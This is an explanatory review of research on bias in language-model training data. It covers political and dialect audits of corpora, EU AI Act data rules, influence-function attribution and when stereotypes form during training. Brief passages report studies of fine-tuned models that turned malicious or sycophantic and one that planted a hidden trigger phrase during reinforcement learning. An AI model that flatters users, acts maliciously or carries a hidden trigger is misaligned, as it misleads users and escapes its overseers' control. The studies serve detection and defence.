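The middle row matters most because nearly all of a corpus is neutral. When the classifier mislabeled a neutral article as partisan, it labeled it left 2.6 times as often as right. The left-to-right ratios in the four pretraining and mid-training datasets range from 2.3 to 3.1, so these errors alone could produce very similar ratios.

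The counts alone cannot establish that the Pile leans left, because the classifier's errors could produce the same counts in a corpus with no partisan text. If 28% of the documents in such a corpus resembled neutral news articles, and the classifier correctly labelled the rest neutral, it would label 3.9% of the corpus left (28% of 14.1%) and 1.5% right (28% of 5.5%). Ceron and colleagues found those same shares in the Pile. The Pile surely does contain partisan text, and 28% is probably too high, since the team found that documents labelled neutral were mostly not about politics.

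The same reasoning does not explain the figure for supervised fine-tuning. The classifier labelled only 242 of those documents right-leaning. Even if all 242 were really neutral, the same kind of error would have produced only about 620 of the 2,863 left labels, leaving more than 2,200 unexplained. Right-leaning documents misread as left could account for only about 20 more. If there were enough right-leaning documents to produce more of these errors, the classifier would have recognised most of them, and the number of right labels would be higher.

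On the same assumptions, classifier error could account for at most 41% of the left labels in the preference-tuning data, but up to 82% in Dolmino, 93% in Dolma and all of them in RefinedWeb and the Pile. The evidence of a left-leaning imbalance is therefore much stronger for the fine-tuning data than for the pretraining data. However, the team tested the classifier on news articles, while fine-tuning data consists of prompts and answers, so its error rates may differ. For errors to explain the whole imbalance in the fine-tuning data, the classifier would have to mistake neutral chat text for left-leaning text about 12 times as often as for right-leaning text. That seems unlikely, but a few hundred human labels on fine-tuning examples would settle the question.

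The classifier is also a language model, and Ceron and colleagues cite several studies in which such models lean left. A classifier with a political lean may label text that matches its lean as neutral and opposing text as partisan, or it may recognise familiar arguments more readily. Llama misclassified right-leaning articles as left four times as often as it misclassified left-leaning articles as right. This could come from the model's own lean or from the test, where most of the news sites lean left and some of the "neutral" articles may therefore sit slightly left of centre. Repeating the audit with classifiers from several developers would help, though models trained on similar web text may share the same errors.

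As a second check that didn't use the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets whose political lean was already known from the human ratings. Dolma had 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones, or 5.4 times as many from the left. But popular American news sites include more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones, so the team gave documents from right-leaning outlets more weight. After this correction, left-leaning outlets supplied 59% of the weighted total in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino, or between 1.5 and 1.9 documents for each right-leaning one.

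This is evidence of a modest lean in the pretraining data, smaller than the classifier's estimate. The size of the lean depends on the baseline, as it did for fictional nurses. The uncorrected figure compares the corpus with an even split, while the corrected figure compares it with the split among existing news sites. The check also covers only about 1% of the sampled documents and leaves out blogs, which supply a larger share of right-leaning text.

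### Do models hold the views in their data?

The audit also compared the data with the models' answers. Ceron and colleagues took 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites and grouped them into eight areas, such as migration and welfare. They put each statement to a model in 72 ways, with different wordings and instructions, and sampled 30 answers each time, for 2,160 answers per statement. The model's stance on a statement is

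S = (A − D) / (A + D)

where A is the number of times it agreed and D the number of times it disagreed. A score of 1 means it always agreed, and a score near 0 means it kept changing its answer. The team then averaged these into a score for each policy area, giving more weight to statements on which the model was consistent.

The team scored the training data with the same formula, using the numbers of documents that support and oppose a policy and counting only documents already labelled left or right. In Dolma, 32% of these supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, which gives a score of about 0.78. For free-market economic policy, 5% were supportive and 13% were opposed, which gives a score of about −0.44.

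The scores for models and data had an average correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. Individual pairs ranged from 0.63 for Pythia, which was not statistically significant, to 0.93 for two fine-tuned stages of OLMo 2. Each correlation is based on only eight policy areas. The labels are also rough, since the classifier that judged the documents' stances scored 65% on a standard accuracy measure that combines false alarms and misses, and 53% on law and order, its worst area.

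We would expect a high correlation if models absorb political views from their data, but it is weak evidence that they do, because the pretraining datasets also had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with one another. OLMo 2's views must therefore match Falcon's training data almost as well as its own, although it was not trained on Falcon's. Such a broad comparison cannot identify which corpus, if any, caused the model's answers, and Ceron and colleagues accept that their correlation does not establish causality. These comparisons can also easily go wrong. In one policy area, models supported an "open foreign policy" while pretraining documents did not, apparently because the statements were mostly about the European Union and the documents were about matters such as Guantanamo and the war in Ukraine.

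### Counting a rare dialect

Deas and colleagues used a 2016 classifier that estimates whether a text resembles the English of African American, White, or other groups of Twitter users. By this measure, African American Language made up at most 0.18% of documents in any corpus, and between 0.01% and 0.12% in most. The share was 0.007% in RedPajama and 0.0009%, or about one document in 110,000, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages.

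The team calls the dialect underrepresented relative to the US population. That comparison is loose, because not every African American uses the dialect and people who speak it may not write it. But the gap would still be large if the baseline were much lower.

Three native speakers with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the texts that the classifier had picked out from a widely used corpus, C4. They rejected more than half:

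| Classifier's confidence | C4 documents | Readers who found the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 120 | 23.0% |

(The last column gives the share of texts that the readers judged to contain features of the dialect.)

The classifier was wrong more often when it was more confident. Many of the rejected texts were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These words are useful for predicting who wrote a tweet but much less useful for identifying the grammar of a web page.

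The readers' judgements, weighted by the number of documents in each row, imply that about 42% of these labels were correct. If that held for everything the classifier flagged in C4, the true share would be about 0.03%, less than half the reported 0.07%. This kind of problem is hard to avoid when the text is rare, because the classifier would produce that many false labels even if it were wrong about only one C4 document in 2,200.

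Correcting for false labels makes the dialect look even rarer, so this error does not weaken the team's main conclusion. Documents that the classifier missed could weaken it. The readers saw only texts that the classifier had picked out, so they could not judge how much of the dialect it overlooked, especially in long pages partly in mainstream English. An auditor could estimate this by having native speakers read a sample of the rejected text, but the dialect is so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

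Human readers can also judge things that a count leaves out. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts that did contain features of the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. Between 12% and 15% of the documents flagged in the two versions of C4 shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on this text could learn an exaggerated version of how people speak.

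People are not always reliable judges either. Researchers measure agreement between readers with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The readers' kappa was 0.75 on whether a text contained the dialect, but −0.02 on whether it reinforced a stereotype. The team's finding that 24.5% of the texts in the filtered version of C4 reinforce stereotypes therefore depends heavily on who was reading. Deas and colleagues see the disagreement as a reason to involve more speakers of the dialect in building models.

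### Testing the filters

An audit can examine the filters used to produce a corpus as well as the text that remains. C4's creators removed pages that contained any word on a block list, and a second version of the corpus skips this step. The block list removed less than 8% of all documents but 37% of those that the classifier had labelled African American Language. It also changed the mix of dialect features in the remaining text. Dropping the verb "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering but was much less common afterwards.

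Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters, which score text for language, toxicity or quality. They gave each filter equal numbers of web documents that the classifier had labelled as African American English and as White mainstream English, and 13 of the 16 filters were more likely to remove the African American English documents.

This result is less certain than it looks because the team chose documents that the classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence, and in C4 the readers had confirmed less than a third of such labels. If many of the documents were lists of search terms, a good quality filter should remove them. The documents labelled African American were also shorter on average. A second experiment used recorded conversations, song lyrics and tweets, where the source of the language was clearer. Most filters favoured the conversations, but the experiment compared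 types of African American Language with one another, not with mainstream English. A fairer test would give the filters the same content in both dialects, as a correspondence test sends the same application under different names.

### Measuring attitudes towards groups

A corpus can mention a group often and still portray it badly. The simplest check is to find words that appear unusually often near the group's name, much as pointwise mutual information (PMI) does. Udagawa and colleagues found that this mostly finds obvious associations, such as "Palestinian", "Syrian" and "Lebanon" among the words most associated with "Arab".

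They therefore added a measure of regard, which is whether a sentence presents the people it mentions positively, negatively or neutrally. Each word gets two scores. The first is how often it appears in sentences about the group, divided by the average for comparable groups. The second is how often those sentences have a given regard, such as negative, divided by the average for the three kinds of regard. The final score is the smaller of the two, so a word ranks high only if it is both typical of the group and typically negative.

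Suppose "terrorist" appeared four times as often in sentences about one group as in sentences about the average group, and 80% of those sentences were negative. The first score is 4. The average share for three kinds of regard is one third, so the second score is 0.8 divided by 1/3, or 2.4. The final score is the smaller of the two, 2.4. With this method, the words most negatively associated with "Arab" in a sample of Common Crawl included "terrorist" and "bomb".

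The team compared its results with an existing list of stereotypes about 53 nationalities. The new method's top 500 words for each nationality included 47% of the negative stereotypes on the list, compared with 25% when the team used frequency alone.

Unexpectedly, white people had the highest share of negative sentences of any racial or ethnic group, at over 20%. The examples suggest that this is because writers often mention a white person's race only when it matters to the story, as it tends to in reports of racist attacks or police violence. The figure covers only sentences that call somebody white, which are a small and unusual part of the text about white people.

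Udagawa and colleagues suggest that a fair corpus should have a similar balance of regard for every group. As a trial, they removed negative sentences until these made up no more than 1% of the sentences mentioning any group. "Supremacist" then appeared near "white" at 19% of its earlier rate, and "terrorist" near "Arab" at 46%. The team did not train a model on the filtered corpus, so the trial does not show whether filtering makes a model less biased. Equal regard is also a debatable standard, because enforcing it would remove many accurate reports of racist assaults, and a model that had seen few of them would know less about the world.

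The labels also come from Mixtral, which the team acknowledges may be biased. The team's small regard classifier scored 0.82 to 0.91 on a test set, depending on how the scores were averaged, but Mixtral models had also checked that test set, so the score mostly measures how closely the small model matches Mixtral. For the earlier step of deciding whether a word refers to a person, the team compared models with people on a few groups, and the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

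### What outsiders can do when the data are secret

All of these audits depended on open data, but the companies behind most leading chatbots do not release their training corpora.

Outsiders who can't inspect a secret corpus can study open ones instead. Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, and the political stances of Dolma, RefinedWeb and the Pile match closely, which suggests that a secret corpus built from the same web pages would look similar. Open corpora are a less useful guide to licensed books, users' conversations or fine-tuning data. In the political audit, the fine-tuning sets differed from the web corpora far more than the web corpora differed from one another.

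Auditors can also look for traces of the data inside a model trained on it. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. They then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and recorded which features responded to 665 prompts about themes such as marriage, class and duty. The most prominent themes were gender and kinship, which fits the novels.

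However, the researchers already knew what was in the books and chose the 11 themes to look for. Working out the contents of an unknown corpus with trillions of tokens is much harder, and a theme's strength inside a model does not show how many documents contained it. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which companies that keep their data secret usually withhold too. Outsiders can still test the model's answers and decisions for bias, but these tests do not show where a bias came from.

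Developers could make outside audits easier, without publishing the full corpus, by releasing a record of each document's source and a sample of the text that each filter removed. The Pile lacks web addresses, so Ceron and colleagues could not analyse where its political text came from. The effect of C4's block list can be measured only because a version of the corpus without it exists.

### What EU law requires

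Article 10 of the EU AI Act will soon require developers of high-risk AI systems that use trained models to examine their data. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include those used for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must record where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the data are supposed to measure. It must look for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. It must also identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the people and places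 the system is intended for.

Article 10 sets no numerical limits, but it partly settles which baseline to use, because a hiring tool for Spain needs data that suit applicants in Spain. This requirement is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, which has no particular population of users. A company that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may not know what is in the training corpus. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs to comply, but it doesn't explicitly give the provider a right to inspect the corpus.

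Checking for bias often requires knowing who belongs to which group, and European privacy law tightly restricts the use of data on race, religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. *Article 4a* of the EU AI Act makes an exception when using such data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. All of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
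- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data and why nothing else would work.

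The ban on sharing makes it difficult for an independent auditor to repeat the check with the same data.

This exception was previously in Article 10 and covered only providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved it to Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. They may check for bias this way but do not have to. The National Law Review reported that, before the change, the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the exception narrow and strictly necessary.

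The same regulation postponed Article 10, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, companies can therefore use sensitive data to look for bias under Article 4a, but Article 10 does not yet require them to check for it.

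## Can a model's bias be traced to particular documents?

An audit can count slanted documents but cannot show which of them made a model biased. Data attribution tries to show this by estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. If it worked well for bias, developers could delete the responsible documents and keep the rest of the corpus. It works moderately well on small fine-tuning sets, but the evidence on huge pretraining corpora is discouraging, partly because the methods are rough and partly because a common stereotype may not come from any particular documents.

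### Removing a document and retraining

The most direct test is to train a model, measure its bias, delete one document, train again from the beginning and measure again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, call the difference the document's differential bias:

ΔB = B(full corpus) − B(corpus without the document)

B can be any measure of bias, such as the stereotype score. If ΔB is positive, the document made the model more biased.

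This takes a new training run for every document, and a pretraining corpus can hold billions of them. Even with unlimited computing power, chance would obscure the result. Training starts from random parameters and usually shuffles the data, so two runs on the same corpus give slightly different models. Yahia and colleagues found a 4-point spread in stereotype scores between such runs, which is far larger than the change one document among billions would normally make. Brunet and colleagues therefore removed documents in sets and averaged over several training runs.

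Quicker estimates have the same noise. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and changed only the order of two images. One of them received a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower score when it came later.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer, called the query, would change if one document were given very slightly more weight in training instead of being deleted. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

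At the end of training, the parameters θ should sit where the average loss is lowest, so the loss has no slope in any direction. Now give one document a small extra weight ε. Its gradient d lists the slope of its own loss for each parameter. This upsets the balance, and the parameters shift by Δθ until the slopes cancel again:

H Δθ + ε d = 0, so Δθ = −ε H⁻¹ d

H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's curvature, which records how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. If q is the gradient of the query's loss, that loss changes by qᵀΔθ, which equals −ε qᵀH⁻¹d. Leaving out −ε gives the influence score:

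influence = qᵀ H⁻¹ d

The score is the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the document gradient. A positive score means that training on the document made the answer more probable. Deleting the document from a corpus of n documents corresponds to setting ε to −1/n, which raises the query's loss by the score divided by n.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the query gradient is (1, 2). Two documents have these scores:

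| | Document A: (0.5, 1) | Document B: (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature 1 and 1 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Curvature 1 and 4 | 0.5 + 2/4 = 1.0 | 2 − 2/4 = 1.5 |

In the top row, the Hessian is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and A looks much more influential than B. In the bottom row, the rest of the corpus holds the second parameter in place four times as firmly, so a push on it has a quarter of the effect. A pushes mostly on that parameter, so it loses most of its score. B's push on that parameter worked against the answer, so weakening it raises B's score above A's.

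Nobody can calculate the full Hessian of a large model, because it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that means 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The simplest method, GradSim, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates curvature from how compressed gradients vary together across examples. K-FAC builds an approximation for each layer out of smaller matrices.

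The formula also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate this assumption, so only an experiment can show whether the scores measure what they are supposed to.

### Do the scores find the right text?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores in an experiment where they knew which training sentences should rank highest. They trained one GPT-2-style model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentence containing a chosen grammatical construction, such as a reflexive ("The boy hurt himself"). They kept only the test sentences that the full model got right and the other got wrong, because the ability to get these right had probably come from the removed text. Then they scored a sample of 5 million training sentences. To focus the scores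 on grammar, they subtracted each sentence's influence on a wrong version of the test sentence ("The boy hurt herself") from its influence on the right one. Finally, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the construction.

The removal generally worked. In the largest models, trained on 5.6 billion tokens of text, accuracy on phrases like "not playing anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team ran a similar test with facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, by removing sentences that mentioned both names and some that mentioned only one.

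| Property | Correct sentences in the top ten, best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% | worse |
| Word order in questions | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words like "anymore" | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexives | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | up to 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | up to 26% | worse |

Of the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. GradSim was the weakest throughout, so the curvature correction is worth the extra computation. But a plain keyword search, which doesn't use the model at all, beat every influence method on reflexives.

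Facts were also difficult because removing the text about them lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 percentage points, leaving just 261 Wikipedia facts that the full model knew and the model trained without that text did not. When K-FAC ranked sentences for these facts, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. A sentence about Paris that never mentions France may be irrelevant, or it may have taught the model something useful about Paris. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* likewise found keyword search better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact, and noted that other documents can still influence the prediction.

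An auditor looking for bias would face the same uncertainty, because a high-scoring document with no visible stereotype could be a scoring error or a real but indirect cause. The auditor would have to retrain the model to find out. Using a second method may not help. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and found that methods based on gradients, internal activity, text similarity and shared words agreed little about which documents mattered.

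### Tracing a trait instead of one answer

Bias is a pattern across many answers, and an influence score explains only one of them. Incidental wording in an answer can also lead the search to irrelevant documents. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose violent advice about revenge happened to mention identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training text about legal terms and tax relief.

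Their alternative traces a concept direction, a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks an idea. The activity at one layer is a list of numbers, a, and the direction is another list, v. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives v·a, which measures how strongly the idea is present. The gradient of v·a then replaces the query gradient. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025, are concept directions for character traits. Researchers can find one by taking a model's average activity in answers that show the trait and subtracting its average in answers that do not.

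The new score is as slow to calculate as the old one, so Kowal and colleagues derived a shortcut. Let J be the matrix that describes how the activity responds to small changes in the parameters, and g the gradient of a training example's loss with respect to the activity. By the chain rule, the score is:

−vᵀ J(query) H⁻¹ J(example)ᵀ g

The minus sign is needed because a document supports an answer by lowering its loss but supports a trait by raising v·a. Three approximations simplify the expression:

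1. Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as GradSim does.
2. Replace the product of the two J matrices with the identity matrix as well, which leaves −vᵀg.
3. Since −g is the direction in which training pushes the activity, estimate it by comparing the activity for the training answer with the activity for the model's own answer to the same prompt.

The result is v·(a(training answer) − a(own answer)), called the projection difference, which the persona-vector researchers were already using. A version that takes even less compute, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer, so it can be misleading. If the training answer and the model's own answer both score 3 for flattery, the vector filter gives 3, while the projection difference gives 0 because the example teaches the model no more flattery than it already shows.

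| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | – |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 |

The times for the two slow methods don't include calculating the inverse Hessian, so the real advantage of the shortcuts is larger.

Kowal and colleagues checked the rankings by retraining. They used four fine-tuning sets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong: slanted opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic. They removed the highest-ranked examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the rest, and had another language model score its answers for malice from 0 to 100. Removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence reduced malice most on all four sets. Fine-tuning on only the most influential part of the insecure code produced a malice score roughly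 ten times that of the full set, which scored about 1. The shortcuts did well when the training examples resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the faulty arithmetic.

The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a base model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on just the 5% of examples that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with a malice score of 0.8.

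These tests covered malice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) but not social bias, even though the opinions set contained invented statistics about Muslims and a made-up German plot to dominate Europe. A direction for gender or political lean would fit the same formula, but it might be harder to isolate than malice and would need its own retraining test.

### Studies aimed directly at bias

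The clearest success comes from word embeddings, which are much simpler than language models. Brunet and colleagues could score every document's effect on bias because the calculation splits into a small separate problem for each word. They measured whether science words were closer to male words, and arts words closer to female words, in embeddings trained on Simple English Wikipedia and on 20 years of New York Times articles.

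Removing the ten highest-scoring Wikipedia articles cut the measured bias by 40%, while removing ten chosen by a method based on word-pair counts cut it by only 4%. In every setup, the predicted changes in bias correlated almost perfectly with the changes after retraining. In the New York Times corpus, removing 0.07% of articles reversed the bias.

Such large effects from so few articles partly reflect a weakness in the measure. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were among the rarest words in the test. A few articles can greatly change a rare word's embedding, so the score can change much more than the general association between men and science. Larger removals had broader effects. Removing 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the corpus, nearly eliminated the measured bias in embeddings from a different program,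 word2vec.

A high score alone doesn't justify deleting an article. The high-scoring articles included obituaries of male scientists and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of whom were men. These are accurate records, and someone who wants a model to reflect the world as it was would keep them.

No study appears to have done the same for a social stereotype in a large language model's pretraining corpus. The closest is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026), which examined a moral viewpoint instead. It studied Wikipedia passages by volunteers who add material on animal welfare, and one of the researchers is such a volunteer. The researchers mixed 118 of these passages with 118 unrelated ones, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on them, and estimated each passage's influence with a method that works backwards through the whole training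 run. In each of five runs, the ten most influential passages for questions about animal welfare all came from the volunteers. For other questions about the same companies and organisations, about half of the top ten did, as expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the method can match passages to a topic, but weak evidence that it can detect slant, because none of the comparison passages was about animal welfare. Neutral passages on the subject might have scored just as highly, and the researchers suggest testing this in future work. They also measured how well the model predicted text, not what it would tell a user. Half of their tiny collection came from the campaign, whereas in a real corpus the same passages would be a minute fraction.

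### Why a widespread stereotype is harder to trace

A stereotype can rest on millions of sentences, so deleting one may change very little, whereas deleting one of only three documents that state a fact removes a third of the evidence for it. In the invented corpus used earlier to explain word associations, "nurse" appeared with "she" in 300 windows of text and with "he" in 50, so the best prediction gave "she" a probability of 85.71%. Removing one of the 300 windows lowers it to 85.67%. In a corpus 10,000 times as large with the same proportions, removing one window lowers it by about four millionths of a percentage point. Lowering it to 50% would require removing 2.5 million of the 3 million windows that pair "nurse" with "she".

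Most of those windows would contain sentences like "The nurse said she would be back", which nobody would call biased. Even a perfect attribution method would return millions of ordinary sentences with almost equal scores, so small errors in an imperfect method would determine their order.

In experiments, accuracy fell long before the numbers got that high. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. They varied how many documents supported each fact, then measured the share of the right documents that each method ranked at the top. As the number of supporting documents rose from 1 to 50, that share fell from about 90% to below 10% for a method called TRAK, and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test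 questions reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

Tracing is difficult partly because the usual score averages over a whole document, although only a few words carry the fact. The standard loss also multiplies each word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives that word. A word predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight, so the associations that a model has learned best can be the hardest to trace. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. However, 50 documents is far fewer than millions, and the invented facts had distinctive names that even a keyword search could find.

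Influence is also spread across more documents for some kinds of learning than for others. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models depend less on individual documents when they reason through a problem than when they recall a fact. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, found a similar difference between literary style and facts. They gave a model one extra training step on the passages their method ranked highest and measured how much this changed the probability of a sentence. The top passage had a larger effect than the top 20 together for encyclopedia text, whereas for literary text the top 20 had nearly five times the effect of the top one. Stereotypes are probably more like style than facts in this respect.

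Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that should depend on specific examples, because their test would not work otherwise. Their results were modest, and results for a stereotype would likely be worse. Studying large groups of documents, such as all the text from one type of website, may be more useful because their combined effect can be large enough to distinguish from chance.

### What attribution can do for fine-tuning sets

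Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so it is practical to remove suspicious examples and retrain. Panda and colleagues tested this with political slant. They took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples, added 50 subtly negative answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. On ten test questions per subject, negative answers rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion.

The new method compares gradients recorded throughout training, with and without a given example, and measures how easy it is to tell the two sets apart. An existing method, LESS, compares only averages, so it can miss an example that matters at just a few points in training. One such example was a story about Biden's childhood that ended with doubts about the unity "he often preaches". The new method ranked more than 60% of the slanted Biden answers in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for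 LESS and the 20% expected by chance. An auditor who read that top fifth, a little over 200 examples, would still miss nearly 20 of the 50 slanted answers.

Attribution can also confuse style with content. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 toxic or unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They then repeated the test after adding safe look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. A score of 1 means that every harmful example ranks above every harmless one:

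| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activity (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| WildGuard, a trained safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Deleting these look-alikes could make a model worse, since they teach it how to respond safely. However, Jiao and colleagues found that removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made a retrained model safer. When developers already know what kind of content they are looking for, a classifier is usually the better tool. Attribution is more useful when they have noticed a slant but don't know what kind of example caused it.

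Tracing can also be applied to the judgements used in preference tuning. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reversed some labels in a preference set to imitate raters who favour long or flattering answers. Influence functions detected the altered labels better than the other methods tested, but they needed a carefully chosen set of unbiased comparisons as a reference. For political or social bias, someone would first have to decide what counts as unbiased.

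*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) links fine-tuning examples to the internal features that guide a model's decisions. It exposed religious stereotyping in a base model and found that some examples mainly affected features they were not meant to change. Reading a fine-tuning set may therefore not reveal how it will change a model, and models can even pick up some traits from unrelated text. Counting words may not explain a bias either. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found 7.7% more female than male words in a fine-tuning set, but judged this surplus too small to explain why the model had begun to favour female characters.

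Tracing bias to its source is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own training answers during training. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a hidden trigger phrase during this stage and tested whether attribution could find the answers that had taught it to the model. Once training had saturated, fluent writing could act as a proxy for the planted behaviour, so a search that seemed to work might only have been finding well-written answers.

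## Does bias come from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

Tracing a bias to a stage of training is easier than tracing it to particular documents, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Researchers can test these to see when a bias appears. The stage affects what organisations can do about the bias, because few can afford to repeat pretraining but many can repeat fine-tuning.

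The evidence suggests that bias comes from both stages, but that the kinds of bias differ. Word associations, such as the one between nurses and women, form early in pretraining and mostly survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has more influence on the opinions, tone and caution in a chatbot's answers.

### Stereotypes appear early in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. They followed one of them, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, through every stage. These are its stereotype scores on CrowS-Pairs, in per cent:

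| Checkpoint | Overall | Gender | Race | Nationality | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46 | 57 | 53 | 38 | 28 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 55 | 60 | 56 | 46 | 41 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58 | 63 | 58 | 51 | 43 |
| End of pretraining | 60 | 65 | 59 | 53 | 44 |
| End of mid-training | 60 | 62 | 60 | 53 | 48 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 65 | 57 | 56 | 41 |
| After preference tuning | 60 | 66 | 56 | 58 | 42 |
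| Finished chat model | 60 | 66 | 56 | 58 | 41 |

Yahia and colleagues found that the main rise in one model's stereotyping came within the first 6.8% of pretraining, or 130,000 of about 1.9 million steps. Nearly two thirds of the total rise had happened by step 10,000. In the other models they followed, stereotyping also rose early and then levelled off.

The overall score barely changed during fine-tuning, partly because rises in some categories offset falls in others. Between the end of mid-training and the finished chat model, the score fell by nearly 4 points for race and rose by about 5 for nationality and 3 for gender. The largest change, a fall of 7.5 points for sexual orientation, was a net shift of only seven sentence pairs out of 93.

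The stereotype score rose at about the same time as the model's ability to predict the last word of a story passage, and the two had a correlation of 0.90 across 40 pretraining checkpoints. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

Comparing sentences is more informative. For each pair of test sentences, the team counted how often the relevant words appear within 40 words of each other in a sample of the model's own training corpus. For example, one pair describes Italy as full of "lazy" or "diligent" people, so the team calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of "Italy" with each adjective and subtracted one from the other. It then tested whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a larger difference, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length.

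Untrained models showed no such relationship. The relationship became statistically significant by training step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older family of open models, and it lasted through OLMo 2's fine-tuning. This supports the idea that models learn stereotypes from words that appear together, although only training on an altered corpus could confirm that the word counts are the cause.

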